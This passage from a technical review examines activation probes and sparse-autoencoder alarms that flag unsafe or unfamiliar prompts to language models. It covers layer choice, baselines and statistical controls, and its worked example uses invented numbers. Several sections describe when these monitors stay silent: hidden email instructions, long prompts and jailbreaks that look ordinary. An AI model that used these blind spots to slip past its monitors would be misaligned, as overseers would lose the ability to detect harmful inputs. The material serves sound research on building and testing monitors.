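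*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models, using only safe prompts for training. The method groups the prompts' SAE codes into clusters and adapts the SAE slightly to each cluster. It then assigns a new prompt to the nearest cluster and scores it by the reconstruction error of that cluster's SAE. A simpler version skips the adaptation and scores the prompt by its distance to the cluster's centre, counting only the latents most often active on safe prompts.

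Across six models, the reconstruction score detected unsafe prompts with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.92. A plain Mahalanobis distance scored within 0.005 of it on four of the models, but was clearly worse on GPT-OSS-20B (0.84 against 0.92). Methods that used one compressed representation for all safe prompts did substantially worse than the clustered ones, perhaps because safe prompts on different topics, such as coding and medicine, have little in common. A supervised probe trained on unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99.

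An alarm trained only on safe data is thus a poor substitute for a probe when examples of the harm exist, but it is useful for harms nobody has collected examples of yet. Chen and colleagues also found that about 1% labelled data brought the clustered methods close to the best achievable performance. Unsafe prompts tended to fall into a few of the clusters, and a few labels were enough to adjust the scores there.

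The pattern of active latents can also be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a method for image classifiers that flags an image if its latents differ too much from the average for the class the model predicted.

### Counting active latents

An SAE trained on familiar text may need more latents than usual to describe an unfamiliar activation. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley et al., 2026) tested this on a small GPT-2 model trained only on simple stories without typos. Putting a typo in every word of a story raised the number of different latents active over the text by nearly 30%.

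They combine this effect with the reconstruction error in what they call an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log[ (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ ]

Here s is the median squared error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which latent i is active. The second term gives more weight to rare latents. A latent active on 1% of training examples adds 4.6 times its value, and one active on half of them adds nothing.

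On the small model, with errors in 80% of words, a threshold on this score two standard deviations above the clean average correctly classified 97.7% of clean samples and 99.8% of altered ones. With errors in 20% of words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text. The overlap was also greater on Llama-3.1-8B than on the small model, presumably because Llama's training data included many typing errors. Yet errors in only 5% of words reduced Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 66.7% to 51.0%. The score may therefore be least able to detect small changes that already reduce accuracy substantially.

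On the small model, the average score was 528 for clean stories, 569 for stories with errors in half the words and 600 for Shakespeare. These scores are reasonable for a detector of unfamiliar text, but an operator who blocked everything above 590 would block much of Shakespeare and let most of the garbled text through. The detector is better suited to choosing which inputs to send to a slower, more capable classifier.

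Suresh and colleagues also found that successful jailbreaks on Llama activated more latents at the last token than failed ones did. A detector based on extra active latents distinguished the two groups with 67.8% accuracy. All the prompts in this test were adversarial, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts the detector would flag.

Counting active latents can't detect a shift with a TopK SAE, because it activates the same number on every token. A monitor can then use only the reconstruction error and which latents are active. Suresh and colleagues therefore used only SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Even when the count can vary, a natural change in the input may hardly affect it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured a rise from 60 to 64 latents when Gemma-2B read code.

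Different alarms may fail on different inputs. The energy score and the Mahalanobis distance were almost uncorrelated (−0.07) when 20% of words had errors, but their correlation rose to 0.66 when 80% did. An operator could combine the two to catch more of the mild changes, but this would also produce more false alarms.

### When the alarm stays silent

A danger signal can be obvious in one discarded direction and still be hard to detect in the total error. Suppose a projection keeps 20 of 4,096 directions, and ordinary inputs vary independently along each of the other 4,076 with a variance of 0.01. Their squared error averages about 40.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. A danger signal of size 1 along one discarded direction is ten standard deviations from normal in that direction, so a probe trained on that direction would almost never miss it. But the signal adds only 1 to the total squared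 error, so an alarm based on that total, with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, would catch only about 30% of such inputs.

Li and colleagues found the same difficulty in image classifiers. When they used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose how many principal components to include in the Mahalanobis distance, its AUROC improved by more than ten points on average. But the components that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an operator who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can't choose the right components in advance.

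The alarm also fails if the model gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training did not require it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. On harder datasets, even a linear classifier trained on both the familiar and the unfamiliar images could not fully separate their features. A language model learns to predict all kinds of text and probably keeps more distinctions than a three-class image model, so overlap may be a smaller problem for activation monitors. It could still occur when a distinction rarely helps to predict the next word.

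Malicious inputs can also look mostly ordinary. Fomin tested a classifier that assigns each prompt to the closer of two groups, malicious or harmless, by Mahalanobis distance. With whole datasets held out, its overall accuracy was 76.0%, about six points below the probe on raw activations. The gap was much larger on BIPIA, where the classifier scored 32.0% and the probe 63.1%. An instruction hidden in a normal email leaves most of the text unchanged, so the email's activation may stay close to those of harmless messages.

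Shortcuts are the hardest case, because they can fail on inputs that are individually familiar. In the earlier example, the true signal and the shortcut disagree on 23% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs. An alarm set for 5% false positives can't flag disagreements that are this common in the source data, so it doesn't go off when the probe's AUROC drops from 0.98 to 0.65. An operator who compared thousands of inputs at once might notice that disagreements had become more frequent, but would still need labelled target examples to learn which signal had stopped working.

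## Testing whether compression caused the improvement

A compressed probe can beat a raw probe on unfamiliar data for reasons unrelated to compression, because the two often also differ in layer, penalty, pooling or classifier. The main comparison in the Rakuten study, for example, used a random forest on the latents and XGBoost on the raw activations. Each such difference could explain the result and needs its own control.

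### Layers that look alike on familiar data

The difference in layer is the easiest to overlook. Stacey and colleagues trained each of their more than 2,000 answer-correctness probes on 1,800 examples, so differences in the amount of training data could not explain the results. The table gives scores for short answers at five distances between training and test data. A score of 0 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering.

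| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | Llama-3.1-8B, final layer | Gemma 2 9B, middle layer | Gemma 2 9B, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

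On Gemma, the two layers differ by 0.02 on familiar data and by 0.24 when the training data come from several datasets for a different task. Layers near the middle held up best in five of the six models tested. In Qwen-2.5-3B, later layers did better.

Suppose a researcher compares a raw probe on Llama's final layer with an SAE probe on its middle layer, because a public SAE exists for that layer. If the probes were trained on several datasets for a different task, the SAE probe could lead by 0.49 even if the SAE contributed nothing. On familiar data the lead would be only 0.09, so the choice of layer would seem to matter little.

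The final layers may do badly because the model itself compresses its representations there. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) collects several such explanations, including that late layers pull the examples of each class towards a common average and lose distinctions that the middle layers still had. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained for a single task, but *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found a matching pattern in an image model, whose final layers did worse the more the test images differed from the pretraining images. An improvement credited to an SAE could therefore come from reading a layer that the model has compressed less.

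Always using the middle layer is not a safe rule either. Wang and colleagues compared probes on the middle and last layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The two probes were about equally accurate on familiar prompts (99.6% and 99.5%), but on AdvBench the last-layer probe was ten points better (41.7% against 31.7%). On Qwen2.5-14B, the middle-layer probe was slightly better.

The control is to give every method the same layer, chosen without the target data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on its training set. This prevents the choice from favouring the test sets, but ordinary cross-validation gives little basis for choosing between layers that score alike on familiar data. Holding out whole groups of training prompts makes the choice better informed.

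### Penalties, pooling and classifiers

Stacey and colleagues' comparison of linear regressions on the middle layer shows how a weak baseline can make projection look good. With training data from a different task, regression on the raw activations scored 0.05 when fitted by exact least squares, 0.11 with ridge regression and 0.26 when trained by gradient descent, perhaps because gradient descent kept the weights small. Least squares on principal components scored 0.16, so projection roughly tripled the score of exact least squares but did worse than gradient descent on the raw activations.

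So the comparison is informative only if the raw probe's penalty has been tuned. A second control projects the activations onto as many random directions as there are principal components. If the random projection does as well, the gain comes from having fewer inputs, not from the choice of directions. Fomin ran a similar control, removing 16 random directions, and found almost no change.

For SAEs, the equivalent is a random dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder vectors stayed at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.69 on a standard set of sparse-probing tasks, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has found the model's concepts. The tasks did not involve changed inputs, so nobody knows whether the random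 dictionaries would transfer as well.

Pooling can matter as much as the layer. In Stacey and colleagues' tests, averaging over the response and using only its last token scored almost the same on familiar data (0.58 and 0.57). With training data from a different task, averaging scored 0.25 and the last token scored 0.09. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when the SAE probes used every token and the raw probes still used only the last.

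The type of classifier mattered less in the one direct test on malicious prompts. Wang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network on the same activations. All three were 99.0% accurate on familiar data, but only about 23% to 30% accurate on harmless prompts that kept the wording of malicious ones. Decision trees may behave differently because they suit latents better than raw coordinates. A fair comparison therefore runs every classifier on every representation.

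### Lessons from the Gemini probes

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, an ordinary attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks in long ones. The same kind of probe missed 1.3% after training on long prompts, but that training cost 22 times as much. Pooling over ten-token windows, which they also used for long prompts, needed neither compression nor long training prompts. A compressed probe that did well on long prompts would have to beat this change in pooling to show that compression caused the improvement.

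Their results also show why recall should be reported with the false-positive rate. One probe, which added up the highest token scores from 20 learned directions, missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Another missed 5% of attacks spread over several conversation turns but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. No probe or language model was best on every kind of input.

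Kramár and colleagues set thresholds on validation data that differed from the test data, and weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They also trained each probe from 100 random starting points. Choosing the best start on validation data typically lowered the test error by 0.003, while switching from an averaged linear probe to the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025. The start that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they had chosen, so selecting a start on test data would overstate the result.

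With little data and a large shift, the result from one random start can be badly misleading. Stacey and colleagues' final-layer probe for science questions, trained on a different task, scored −0.33 from a single start but averaged −0.02 over five starts.

### Classifiers that read only the words

A probe on activations may detect only differences that word counts would also reveal. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequencies of words and short phrases. On familiar data, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%, while the probes were at least 98% accurate. Tsatsos (2026) generalises from this result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, arguing that in most collections of harmful requests, the harmful and harmless prompts differ so much in vocabulary that a text-only classifier nearly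 matches a probe.

Tsatsos's own tests used harder prompts. XSTest's safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, contain the same alarming words as its unsafe ones. When whole types of prompt were held out of training, the best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.73, and probes on four models had 0.88 to 0.93. On OR-Bench, another set of prompts, the text classifier fell to 0.64 and the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B beat the text classifier by only 0.03. Thresholds transferred even less well. Those that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught between 19% and 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

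If a text-only classifier matches both the raw and the compressed probe on a collection, we can't use that collection to tell which probe detects harm. Other tasks have their own simple baselines. In Stacey and colleagues' tests with short answers, the probability that Llama gave to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training, and no probe trained on a different task came close.

### Selection on target data and lucky test sets

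A researcher who tries many layers, penalties and dictionaries on the target data will find one that does well there. Yoo and Skapars' greedy search for principal components used target labels openly, to show that good subsets existed. Other work uses target data less visibly. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) measured the effect of choosing settings this way for image classifiers across several benchmarks. Ordinary training averaged 68.9% accuracy on new kinds of image with settings chosen on target data, and 67.0% with settings chosen on held-out source data. The effect could be larger for specialised methods. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) recounts that most of their reported gains on a set of coloured digits vanished without selection on the test data.

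Holding out one source collection at a time imitates the real problem better than randomly splitting the source data, but it does not guarantee a better choice. In the 2020 comparison it averaged 63.8%, and most of the drop came from a single dataset.

The result can also depend on the choice of test sets. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested whether adding a sentence after the user's message helps a probe on the message. On Llama, an instruction to read carefully lowered the mean AUROC over nine datasets by only 0.4 points. But AUROC rose on two of the datasets and fell from 83 to 63 on Mosscap, the password-extraction set. Testing only the two that improved would have supported using the instruction.

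Pooling the examples also hides such failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent subsets of shifted data on which models with higher source accuracy did worse, although such models tended to do better on the shifted data as a whole. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

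### A worked test

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has six collections of prompts, each with harmful and harmless examples, and compares six inputs to a logistic-regression probe:

- the raw activation with a default penalty
- the raw activation with a tuned penalty
- 50 random directions, averaged over 20 draws
- the 50 leading principal components
- 50 SAE latents
- the SAE's reconstruction of the activation

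Pooling is the same for all of them, and the last four also have tuned penalties. A classifier based on word counts goes through the same procedure:

1. Set one collection aside as the target.
2. Hold out each of the other five in turn, train on the remaining four and score the fifth. Use the average of these five scores to choose one layer for all the probes and a penalty for each tuned one.
3. Recompute the principal components and reselect the latents from the five source collections, then train on four fifths of their prompts. Use the last fifth to measure AUROC on familiar data and to set a threshold with 5% false positives.
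4. Score the target once, and record the AUROC, the recall and the false-positive rate at that threshold.
5. Repeat with each collection as the target.

The developer also has to recompute the components and latents inside step 2, or the held-out collection would influence its own score. If the developer uses the tuned raw probe to choose the layer, they should repeat the test at the layer where the compressed probes do best on source data. The table gives the AUROC on each target.

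| Target | Words only | Raw, default | Raw, tuned | Random directions | PCs | SAE latents | SAE reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Short questions | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Translations | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Emails | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
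| Tool output | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Chat logs | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mean of the six | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Familiar prompts | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The short questions can be set aside at once, because word counts do about as well there as anything else.

Tuning the penalty raises the raw probe's AUROC by 0.03 or 0.04 on every target and slightly on familiar prompts. Reducing noise should produce this pattern, because noise makes a probe worse on all prompts. The random directions also beat the default raw probe on every target, so restricting the inputs in almost any way helps. Adding source data would be a further check. If four times as many prompts cut the advantage of tuning from 0.04 to 0.01, noise was the cause.

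The principal components beat the tuned raw probe by 0.08 on role-play and 0.07 on emails, make little difference elsewhere, and are 0.03 worse on familiar prompts. This fits the loss of a shortcut that works on familiar prompts but fails on role-play and emails. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because neither tuning nor random directions produced the same gain. The case for a shortcut would be stronger if the gap survived a larger source set. The developer could then look for the shortcut by rewriting the suspected phrases and checking whether the raw probe's score changes.

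On translations, the SAE latents score 0.70 and the tuned raw probe 0.86, which suggests that the SAE lost signal. The reconstruction scores only 0.72, so the limit of 50 latents is not the main cause. To find out whether the SAE discarded the evidence, the developer trains new probes on half of the translated prompts, using their labels, and tests them on the other half. If the raw probe reaches 0.95 and the reconstruction only 0.75, the SAE has removed the evidence or left it in a form a linear probe can't use. If both reach 0.95, the SAE kept the evidence, but the probe trained on the source data didn't learn to use it. The developer must use these labels only for diagnosis, not to choose a method.

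The latents and the tuned raw probe have the same mean, but the latents are 0.10 better on role-play and 0.16 worse on translations.

Alarms need a separate reading. Each cell below gives the recall and then the false-positive rate at the source threshold.

| Target | Raw, tuned | PCs | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 47% / 12% | 49% / 6% | 51% / 5% |
| Short questions | 60% / 5% | 63% / 5% | 57% / 5% |
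| Translations | 36% / 3% | 34% / 3% | 6% / 1% |
| Emails | 29% / 4% | 44% / 4% | 43% / 5% |
| Tool output | 42% / 6% | 64% / 15% | 42% / 6% |
| Chat logs | 53% / 9% | 53% / 9% | 55% / 8% |

The principal components raised recall most on tool output, but this gain mostly doesn't reflect a better ability to tell attacks from benign inputs. AUROC there rose by only 0.01. The probe caught more attacks because all its scores went up, which also more than doubled the false alarms. On role-play the probe did improve, but this hardly shows in the recall because the improvement was in false alarms, which fell by half.

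The last step is to put an interval on the average gain. The principal components beat the tuned raw probe by 0.027 on average. If the sampling of prompts gives each of the six differences a standard error of 0.01, the 95% interval over prompts runs from 0.019 to 0.035. It covers new prompts from the same six collections. A monitor will meet other collections, so the six differences themselves should be the sample. Their standard deviation is 0.038, which gives

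0.027 ± 2.57 × 0.038 / √6

or −0.013 to 0.067, where 2.57 comes from the t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The gain on role-play and emails may be real, but the test has not shown that principal components help on average. For a single further collection the range is wider still, from −0.08 to 0.13.

Against the default raw probe, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.063, with an interval from 0.020 to 0.106. More than half of this gain comes from the penalty, so the comparison makes compression look more effective than it is.

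Even the wider intervals are too narrow, because any two of the six probes share four of their five training collections, so their results are not independent. Tsatsos makes the same point about his eight folds and relies instead on agreement between models and on a separate test set. Adding prompts to the existing collections does not help. With six collections, a method that did better on all six would have a two-sided p-value of 0.03 in a sign test, and doing worse on one would raise it to 0.22.
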